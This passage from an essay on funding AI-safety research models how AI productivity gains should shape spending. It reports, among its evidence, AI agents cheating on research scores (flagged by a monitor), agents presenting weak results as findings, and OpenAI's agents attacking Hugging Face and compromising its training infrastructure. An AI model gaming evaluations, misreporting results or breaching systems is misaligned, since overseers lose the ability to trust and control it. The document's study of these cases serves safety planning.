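Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions. One of his examples is defining deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while pursuing other goals) precisely enough that researchers can write a test for it and trust the result. His team had not yet found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas. In March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to only about double the speed of finding precise questions, with no large change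 for 18 months.

Africa concluded that people with good judgement about research directions become more valuable as execution gets cheaper. In the formula, this holds for any ρ below one. But a planner should increase the share of the budget spent on direction-setting only if ρ is below zero, so Africa's conclusion alone isn't enough to decide how to divide the budget.

Forecasts about which work will lag can go out of date quickly. Africa guessed that well-specified mathematical research would trail machine-learning experiments by 6 to 12 months. He also noted that the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from about 10% a few months earlier. Solving assigned problems is different from choosing which problems to work on, but at that pace the lag could disappear sooner than he guessed.

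Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes how the need for early human work could end. Once AI systems are trustworthy and wise enough, they might improve these qualities in their successors while humans cover weak points such as strategy. Early work then has to reach a threshold, after which AI can also direct the work. The essay leaves open how hard the threshold is to reach, and its approach requires the first systems to do well on messy, conceptual tasks that people can't check. A modeller who believes this account should set a minimum for x instead of keeping ρ constant throughout the crunch period.

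### If the assistants were perfect

A modeller can test a piece of early work by asking whether it would still be useful if the assistants in the crunch period were perfect. Perfect assistants would answer any well-posed question correctly, quickly and at almost no cost, and everyone would know that they did.

If AI assistants were perfect, most earlier code and most experiments on current models would not be useful, because the assistants could redo them at once. This work belongs in the additive model. Decisions about which risks people will accept, agreements between governments, and staff with the authority to act would still be useful, because the assistants couldn't make people agree sooner than they are able to. For work of this second kind, ρ is zero or less.

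Training reviewers and developing ways to check AI output would be unnecessary if the assistants were known to be perfect, but people would still need both if the assistants were perfect and nobody could tell. The modeller should therefore repeat the test with assistants that are perfect but unproven. Work that is useful only in the second test raises k, by reducing the time spent on checking, or the usable-window probability q, by giving people grounds to trust the assistants. She should include its effect in k or q, not as a negative ρ for the whole budget.

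## Estimating the size and length of the gain from evidence

Nobody can measure the late multiplier k directly, because it describes future research. Researchers can measure how much faster people finish particular tasks with current AI tools. To turn that figure into k, a modeller has to know what share of a research project those tasks make up and how much AI already helps.

### From a faster task to the late multiplier

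Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 60 of them ten times as fast. Those 60 hours shrink to six, the other 40 stay as they are, and the project takes 46 hours. The researcher is 2.2 times as fast, not ten times. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work a-fold, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/a).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI covers 90% of the work (s = 0.9) and does it ten times faster (a = 10), the overall speed-up is 5.3. To reach five, which is roughly the multiplier that a six-month window needed at η = 0.3, AI has to cover 89% of the work at a = 10. Even if it did its part instantly, it would have to cover 80%. Better tools for the same tasks soon add little. At s = 0.6, going from tenfold to infinitely fast raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5.

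The share s has to be the share of time before people adopted the tools. After adoption, the 60 hours have become six out of 46, or 13%, and putting 13% into the formula gives a speed-up of 1.13.

The law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every task. Researchers can sometimes make up for a slow task by doing more of a fast one, for example by running many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The general formula is

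[s × a^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution from the previous section. At σ = 0 it reduces to Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches one it becomes a^s. With a = 10, the overall speed-up is:

| Elasticity σ | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 | Share needed for a fivefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 81% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 70% |

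These figures compare work with AI to work without it, but k is measured in units of present-day research, which already uses AI. If today's tools make researchers 2.5 times as productive as they would be unaided, a late speed-up of 5.3 means a k of only 2.1. For AI tools alone to produce a k of five, late researchers would have to be 12.5 times as fast as unaided ones, so AI would have to cover at least 92% of the work. A large speed-up today may be a sign of more to come, but it also raises how much research a planner can buy now, and only further gains count towards k.

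A funder also pays for the AI. If a researcher's output doubles but her AI bills raise the cost of employing her by 40%, each dollar buys only 1.43 times as much output. If assistants let people run more projects at once instead of finishing each one sooner, the returns exponent η still applies to the gain.

### Faster coding and finished software

Software development has the most data, and early results were discouraging. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

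That trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so we can learn little from it about today's. METR started a larger one in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Other developers declined to take part. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most, and cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

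Company records don't depend on who volunteers for a study, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging) per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09-fold. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so the study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026.

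Even this figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider the company a favourable case, since it paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant.

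Developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they adopted AI, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. If safety researchers learn at a similar pace, someone who starts using the tools at the beginning of a six-month crunch period will miss part of the gain. Heavy users may have been busier developers, so this pattern doesn't prove that practice causes the improvement.

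More code also means more to check. At the same company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this measure misses many defects. Human review may be thinning in AI research too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) analysed 2,135 open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

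How much of the extra code reaches users? Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. They counted what developers produced at each stage, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions that developers publish:

| Stage | Output with all AI tools, relative to none |
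|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Sets of saved changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A modeller could report a speed-up of 17 or of 1.3, depending on the row. If each release needs fixed amounts of code-writing and other work, and AI makes the code-writing 17.3 times as fast, a gain of 1.3 in releases implies that code-writing was only about a quarter of the work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, there would be only 1.33 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it at 0.25, so the two are strong complements.

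The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. Releases are also an imperfect proxy for research results. A safety team can learn from an experiment it never publishes, so research may lose less of the gain between the first stage and the last than consumer software does.

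### Speed-ups inside AI companies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR works out what this implies for a researcher's whole output in a note that not all his colleagues agree with (Kwa 2026). He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If σ is one, eight times the code multiplies total output by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

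The total gain implied by eight times as much code hardly depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast to produce that much code, because researchers would move time to other tasks and spend only 17% of their time coding. At σ = 2, coding would have to be only 4.8 times as fast, because they would spend 83% of their time on it. The total gain is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. These are close because the amount of code people write reflects how much they value more of it, as well as how fast they write it.

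The inference fails if people write code for other reasons. AI can make code longer without making it do more. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa gets a total gain of 1.84 to 2.08 after allowing for AI making code 1.83 times as long and speeding up routine code more than high-stakes code. People also use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

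His result conflicts with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found. On Kwa's assumptions, an elasticity that low would require coding to be well over a hundred times as fast, which he considers implausible. The two can be reconciled if much of Anthropic's new code is worth little. In that case, the eightfold rise overstates the increase in useful code, and the true gain is smaller. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

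Computing power limits the gain as well. Kwa cites an argument by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the speed of AI research grows as

(speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

With the same amount of compute, a researcher gain of 2.83 makes research as a whole 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a gain of 3.5. This is consistent with the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic put the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress and added that AI was helping with engineering more than with research judgement. Anthropic has not published its method. The exponent of 0.55 and the returns exponent η both discount extra labour, so applying both to the same gain risks counting one loss twice.

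Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain in a March 2026 company survey, in which the median respondent reported four times the output. Kwa discounts such reports, with good reason, since developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers describe doing in minutes what used to take a day, but his own data show only 30% more releases. Self-reports may be accurate about the tasks people remember, which tend to be the ones where AI worked well, but leave out the tasks that still take as long as before.

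OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. An agent-hour may achieve much more or much less than a human hour, so the ratio does not show that labour quadrupled. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than these counts suggest.

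In the same data, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. If a foundation pays $1,500 a day for a researcher's salary and overheads (an illustrative figure), adding $600 of AI a day means she has to produce 1.4 times as much for a dollar to buy as much research as it did without AI. At $7,000 a day, she has to produce 5.7 times as much. OpenAI pays less than these prices for its own models, and prices may fall, but a foundation saving to buy AI labour should use the price it expects to pay.

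### Research with a score and research without one

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on AI research and reached almost opposite results. One gave the model problems with a score to improve, and the other gave it open questions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and measure how much closer to perfect it scored on three to five public tests. The agents never saw the test questions. A second AI system checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that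 made the model less capable in general. In all ten cases, the best-scoring method also improved scores on a test the agents had not known about.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety work spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from a human idea made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI use, against $150 for a person, so 6.4 hours of work by five agents cost about $130, excluding chips.

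Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people. The agents repeatedly tested their ideas, saw the scores and revised them, while the human researchers submitted an idea without being able to do this. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But it reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

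Anthropic then tried the approach on a much larger system, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, had 60 hours to improve it. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through further training on other tasks. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, so someone needs to check for cheating when gains are measured this way.

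An earlier Anthropic project had a similar result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents did better than human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. There, too, the agents could measure their progress automatically.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks that had no score to aim for. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent with six days, $3,000 of AI use and access to chips. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rated them two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

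The agents did all the engineering without help. They understood the questions and proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, but tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Within ten hours, both had abandoned their most ambitious aims. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers told them that the papers were not good enough, and the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both stopped with more than half the money unspent.

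The sample is only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers. Their results describe mid-2026 systems and will probably become outdated quickly, as METR's first trial did.

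In the formula, a is already large for experiments with a clear score, but the need for judgement limits s, the share of open-ended research that AI can take over. If engineering takes half the time of an open-ended project and the agent does all of it instantly, the project is twice as fast. The gain may be smaller for conceptual work such as threat modelling or policy, because engineering is a small part of it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that AI helped her much less with her emails and grant decisions than it helped machine-learning researchers with their work.

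### Separate multipliers for separate kinds of work

The evidence supports a different k for each kind of work. The following values of s and a are guesses that illustrate the method. "Now" means 2026, "late" means the crunch period, and each speed-up is how much faster work is with AI than without it.

| Kind of work | Now: s and a | Late: s and a | Speed-up now | Speed-up late | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
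| Experiments with a clear score | 0.6 and 10 | 0.95 and 50 | 2.2 | 14.5 | 6.7 |
| Open-ended experiments | 0.5 and 5 | 0.8 and 10 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Conceptual and policy work | 0.2 and 3 | 0.4 and 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Only the first row exceeds the threshold of about five, because AI covers 95% of the work there. At 90%, k would fall to 3.9. So a forecaster who is unsure whether people will still need to do 5% or 10% of the work can't be sure whether this kind of research should wait, however much she knows about the speed of future models.

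The table covers only the gain from AI tools. Better information and greater urgency multiply that gain, as explained at the start, but the studies in this section measure neither. A modeller who raises k from 2.1 to 5 by including a factor for information should say that this factor rests on judgement. She should also avoid applying a k from the first row to a budget that pays mostly for the other two rows.

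Better measurements are possible. Cotra suggested that AI companies run randomised trials when they introduce a new model internally, giving it to some teams earlier than others and comparing their progress. This would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial, since no one would have to give up tools they already had. Part of the difficulty is a lack of good ideas for such studies. In late 2023, her foundation requested proposals for tests of AI agents and, separately, for other kinds of evidence, such as surveys and trials. The second request attracted far less interest.

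### Whether the crunch period has begun

By OpenAI's account, AI had not yet automated most of the company's research and development by September 2026, so the crunch period in Cotra's sense had not begun there. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still chose research priorities, judged results and decided whether to expand or stop a project. Anthropic's assessment in April had also found the acceleration well below a doubling.

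Estimates of when the period will start differ by years, partly because they refer to different events. In July 2026, Kwa guessed that AI could double the overall pace of AI research "in the next year or so". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cotra expected AI to start outperforming the best human experts at all work done on a computer in the early 2030s, but she said so before most of the evidence in this section appeared. The date matters because the threshold for k falls as the window approaches.

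Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described new dangers from faster AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. His statements are evidence of urgency, one of the three sources of a late gain, but they do not show that safety research has become more productive.

Company announcements of research gains are a poor way to date the start, because outsiders cannot check them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but did not mention this in the 81-page document on the new models' capabilities and risks.

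### How fast progress shortens the window

If AI speeds up safety research, it will probably speed up capability research too, which would close the window sooner. Suppose the window ends once AI has advanced by a fixed amount, which would take two years without the speed-up. If capability research becomes c times as fast, the window lasts 2/c years. Spending the same money over a shorter period buys less research, so the threshold for k rises by a factor of c^(1−η).

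With five early years and η = 0.3, a two-year window deserves most of the money once k exceeds 1.9. If capability research is five times as fast, the window shrinks to under five months and the threshold rises to 5.9. If safety research also becomes five times as productive (k = 5), the case for waiting is only as strong as it would be with k = 1.6 and the full two years. A modeller who takes k from a study of AI tools but doesn't shorten the window therefore counts the benefit of the tools and leaves out most of the downside.

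Safety research may also gain less than capability research. Kwa considers a company whose computing power grows eightfold over two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Its AI research then goes 5.1 times as fast, with the researchers contributing a factor of two and the chips a factor of 2.5. If safety teams get the same assistants but no additional chips, and Greenblatt's exponents also apply to them, their research only doubles in speed. Because the window is also about a fifth as long, the case for waiting is weaker than if AI had helped nobody. At η = 0.3, the combined effect is equivalent to a k of 0.64 with the full window.

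These calculations treat c as constant, but faster research may produce better AI researchers, which would speed up research again and shrink the window further as it went on. However, OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and that computing power may become a tighter limit, both of which would slow this feedback loop.

Redirecting AI labour to safety increases the labour available for safety research and also lengthens the window for doing it. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that moves half of its research labour from capabilities to safety, without changing how it divides its chips, slows its capability research to 68% of the earlier speed. This would extend a 12-month window to about 17 and a half months, as long as competitors slow down too.

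OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how companies behave when they are alarmed. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service on which it trains models, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra, OpenAI's newest class of models, went to runs that tested safety and security improvements.

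So a company can redirect computing power to protective work within days. That supports the idea of a gain from urgency, but most of the work went into securing OpenAI's own training environment, and the company did not report how much safety knowledge it gained. The pause was also brief. Adding two weeks to a 12-month window lengthens it by 4% and lowers the threshold for k by less than 3%.

Other projects took up most of the computing power that the restrictions freed. In the week after OpenAI imposed further limits on Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Use by other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. OpenAI interpreted this as researchers moving some of their work to models that the new rules did not cover. A planner who expects an alarm to lengthen the window should ask which work the company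 will stop and what it will use the freed chips for.

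## Solving a full spending model with a late alarm period

The thresholds so far come from models small enough to solve on paper. Combining an uncertain deadline, money that grows, research that goes out of date and a special late period requires a computer. Cook and Corlouer built such a model in October 2022 and published it as a notebook with about 40 inputs that funders can set. Their recommended spending rates are for 2022, and their late period contains an error, but the equations are still a useful starting point. As before, calculations without a named source are original.

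### Money, research and influence

In the model, one funder controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. At every date t she chooses how fast to spend on research (x_R) and on influence (x_I). Research R covers the knowledge, trained people and safe AI systems that would make AGI go well if she had full control over it. Influence I is the control she actually has over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or through laws. Her money M and the two stocks change at the rates

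dM/dt = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^(η_R) × R^(α_R) + λ_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I) × I^(α_I) × c(t) + λ_I × I.

Here r is the return on savings, and each η is a returns exponent. Each α describes how the existing stock affects the cost of new work, which falls as the stock grows if α is positive and rises if α is negative. Each λ is a growth rate, which is negative when the stock loses value by itself. The factor c(t) is how much influence a given sum buys compared with 2015.

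The guesses for research money and research decay appeared earlier. Cook's other main guesses were:

| Quantity | Guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Returns exponent for influence, η_I | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of existing research on new research, α_R | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence on new influence, α_I | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
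| Yearly change in influence, λ_I | −0.25 | −3 to −0.15 |
| Lowest value of c | 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 |

Cook set α_R to zero because he saw reasons to set it either higher or lower. A larger body of research can open up questions that many people can work on at once, but newcomers also have more to read, and a few hard problems may slow everyone down. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, because the companies that listen to a funder may fall behind others. It also becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it. Cook guessed that c had fallen to 0.9 by 2017 and 0.6 by 2022, and would end at a fiftieth of its 2015 level.

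The starting sum came from the assumption that donors linked to effective altruism would commit roughly 15% of their $32.3 billion to AI risk. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion.

### From two stocks to a chance of success

The two stocks combine into preparedness S, in the same way as early and late work did in the earlier formula:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

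The weight γ is 0.6, and ρ, which measures how easily one stock replaces the other, is 0.3. Cook and Corlouer chose this ρ because they thought the problem was mainly technical but couldn't be solved in practice without influencing AI developers. A ρ of 0.3 doesn't quite match that belief, because a funder with ten units of each stock has a preparedness of 10 and would still have 1.8 if she lost all her influence. Influence is indispensable only when ρ is zero or less.

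The chance that an arrival at date t goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness,

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀))),

where l is the steepness and S₀ the preparedness that gives an even chance. Users don't enter S₀ directly. They state how likely success would be if AGI arrived this year, and the notebook works out the rest. The three standard cases were:

- easy, with a 25% chance of success in 2022 and l = 0.2
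- medium, with a 10% chance and l = 0.1
- hard, with a 4% chance and l = 0.05

Preparedness must then rise by 5.5 units for a 50% chance in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

The funder maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of an arrival at date t. Cook and Corlouer fitted it as a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and has a long tail, through two dates that the user supplies. The discount rate d covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. At their 2%, a success in 2100 counts 21% as much as one in 2022. They advised users to leave out futures that will certainly go well or certainly go badly, since those futures raise or lower the score of every schedule equally.

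### Finding the best schedule

A funder can't choose the best spending for each year separately, because money spent this year is gone next year. Optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with such problems, attaches a price to each stock. The price v_M(t) is what one more dollar at date t would add to U, and v_R and v_I do the same for a unit of research or influence. The three prices enter a function called the Hamiltonian:

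H = Q × p × e^(−d × t) + v_M × dM/dt + v_R × dR/dt + v_I × dI/dt.

On the best schedule, a small change in either spending rate leaves H unchanged. For research this means

v_M = v_R × η_R × x_R^(η_R − 1) × R^(α_R),

so the last dollar of research spending is worth exactly as much as a dollar kept. Each price also changes over time, at minus the rate at which H rises with its stock. Without an alarm, the price of money falls at the rate r, because a dollar held today will have grown by next year. The price of research tends to fall as possible arrival dates pass.

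The model calculates the three stocks forward from their 2022 values. At the end of the period, extra research and influence must be worth nothing and the funder must have no money left. A solver tries different starting values for the shadow prices until these conditions hold. Cook and Corlouer used a standard numerical routine with an additional search, and warned that it doesn't always find the best schedule.

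A special case shows what drives the results. Suppose the hazard rate h is constant, α_R is zero and a unit of research always adds the same amount to the chance of success. Research spending then changes every year by

(r − h − d) / (1 − η_R).

With r at 8.5%, h at 10% and d at 2%, research spending falls by 5% a year. The formula for influence spending adds the growth rate of c to the numerator and uses η_I. If c keeps falling by 8% a year, as Cook guesses it did between 2017 and 2022, influence spending falls by about 15% a year. Influence spending also falls faster than research spending in the full model, which Cook and Corlouer attribute to competition.

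The equations on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research organisation where Cook worked, contain three errors. The success function is missing its inverse, and the price equations are missing their minus sign. The influence equation subtracts λ_I × I although λ_I is already negative, so influence would grow by 25% a year instead of shrinking. The equations given here include the corrections.

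### The spending rates of 2022

The best schedules for the years 2022 to 2030 spent roughly these shares of the funder's capital per year, with no alarm:

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were spending at most about 3% a year at the time, and the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. The model's spending rates depend on the 2022 budget, the 2022 stocks and a period that has half elapsed, so a funder in late 2026 would have to run the model again instead of using the rates in the table.

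Whether a harder problem calls for faster or slower spending depends on the time available. With little time, a funder with a hard problem spends fastest, because only a rush can bring her close to the steep part of the success curve. With decades ahead, she spends slowest and lets her money grow first. Her budget also affects whether she can reach the steep part. The best schedule gave U = 0.09 with a tenth of the budget, 0.32 with the full budget and 0.67 with ten times as much, and the richer funder also spent a larger share each year.

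Saving was rarely the best choice when timelines were short. Cook and Corlouer found a case where it was best despite a median arrival year of 2030, but they had to assume a 0.1% chance of success in 2022, a discount rate of 0.5% and research that could largely replace influence.

The gain from good timing was moderate. The best schedule beat spending a constant 4% a year by between less than 2% (high difficulty, 2050 median) and 39% (medium difficulty, 2030 median). It was generally 5% to 15% better than spending just the yearly return on capital.

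In November 2022 Cook added a test in which he drew nearly all the inputs at random and looked for spending rates that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He stressed that he had used few samples.

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) then estimated the value of a better forecast of the arrival date. He compared two views, with median arrivals of 2027 and 2039. A funder who goes from near certainty in one view to near certainty in the other, and changes her schedule accordingly, gains 20% to 40%. If her confidence shifts by less than ten percentage points, she gains almost nothing. A funder who is already undecided between early and late arrival therefore has little reason to delay her decisions for a slightly better forecast.

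### How the alarm works

The main results leave out the fire alarm. When a user switches it on, it sounds at date t, T_FA years before AGI arrives, and the funder can spend a fraction f of her money in that time, at a constant rate. Neither stock gains or loses value by itself during the alarm. If a share f_R of the alarm money goes to research, she spends

y_R = f × f_R × M(t) / T_FA

a year on it, and the research stock grows at a rate of y_R^η × R^α, with values of η and α that can differ from the earlier ones. Solving this gives the stock at the deadline:

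R_end = [R_start^(1−α) + (1 − α) × y_R^η × T_FA]^(1/(1−α)).

Influence is calculated the same way and multiplied by a fixed competition factor. Preparedness then depends on R_end and I_end, and p(t) has to describe the date of the alarm instead of the date of arrival.

Besides half a year for T_FA, Cook and Corlouer assumed the following:

| Quantity | Before the alarm | During the alarm |
|---|---|---|
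| Share of money the funder can spend, f | all | 0.1 (interval 0.01 to 0.5) |
| Returns exponent for research | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Returns exponent for influence | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| α for research | 0 | 0.3 |
| α for influence | 0.3 | 0.3 |

They set f low because a funder may doubt that the alarm is real, hold assets that are hard to sell, or be unable to move money fast enough.

They expected worse returns because of panic and poor coordination, and because the most useful technical work will probably happen inside secure facilities that outsiders can't enter. Leading companies may also resist outside influence because more people with bad intentions are seeking it, and researchers who think AGI is near may care less about money. They also gave reasons to expect better returns. People would know what AGI looks like, could carry out a plan they had refined beforehand and could take risks with their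 reputation that they would avoid earlier. Some people would work harder, and some who had not listened before would start to listen.

They judged that the reasons for worse returns were stronger. At an exponent of 0.05, doubling spending buys only 3.5% more research, compared with 23% before the alarm. They set α to 0.3 because a few highly skilled people with access to the systems would probably do most of the useful research and build directly on what already existed.

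Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders had spent $198 million on research since 2005, growing by 25% a year. Putting that history into the research equation, with money in millions of dollars, gives a stock of about 27 in 2022. If the alarm comes at once and half of the available $400 million goes to research, spending runs at $400 million a year for six months and the stock rises by 7%, to 28.9. Ordinary research at the same spending rate would have added 3.0 units instead of 1.8, so these guesses amount to a late multiplier of about 0.6, which means their model has no late gain with these inputs.

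### Why an alarm might raise early spending

Even so, an alarm helped a great deal in their results. A short alarm, in which the funder spends 10% of her money over six months, gave 36% more utility than no alarm. A long alarm, in which she spends 20% over a year, gave 56% more. The rate of spending is the same in both, so the difference comes from the extra six months. For comparison, a 50% larger budget raised utility by 22%. Cook and Corlouer concluded that it is important both to recognise when AGI is close and to have a plan for that time.

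They also reported that the alarm, "perhaps unexpectedly", raised the spending schedule. But in two places Cook expected an alarm to favour saving. In the note on random inputs that he added to the post, he wrote that the best schedules would probably involve faster spending if there were no alarm spending. In a comment, he wrote that the main results, which leave the alarm out, probably recommend too much early spending if there will be many good ways to spend money after an alarm.

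Different assumptions about the returns to late spending could explain the conflict. For the random inputs, Cook gave the alarm period the same returns as the time before it, so saved money would still buy useful work. With the table's exponents of 0.05 and 0.1, saved money adds very little, so an alarm gives the funder hardly any extra reason to save.

That explains why saving doesn't rise, but early spending went up, so early work must have become more valuable. One cause is the parameter α. By the formula for R_end, an extra unit of research at the start of the alarm is worth

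(R_end / R_start)^α

units at the deadline. If the stock doubles during the alarm, each early unit counts for 1.23 units at α = 0.3. In the example above, where the stock rises by 7%, it counts for only 1.02.

The S-shaped curve probably matters more. Its slope is l × Q × (1 − Q), which increases until the chance of success, Q, reaches one half. If an alarm lifts Q from 10% to 13.6%, each extra unit of preparedness adds 31% more to it. The same 36% relative gain from 32%, the average in the paper's standard case, makes each unit add 13% more. An alarm therefore acts like a larger budget, which also made faster spending best.

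Neither cause would be enough with a logarithmic success function. With that function, an early unit is worth (R_end / R_start)^(α−1) times as much as without an alarm, so an alarm that doubles the stock makes early research 38% less valuable. Whether an alarm should raise or lower present spending depends on the shape of the success function as well as the late exponents, and this model is weak evidence either way.

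### A late return that depends on the unit of money

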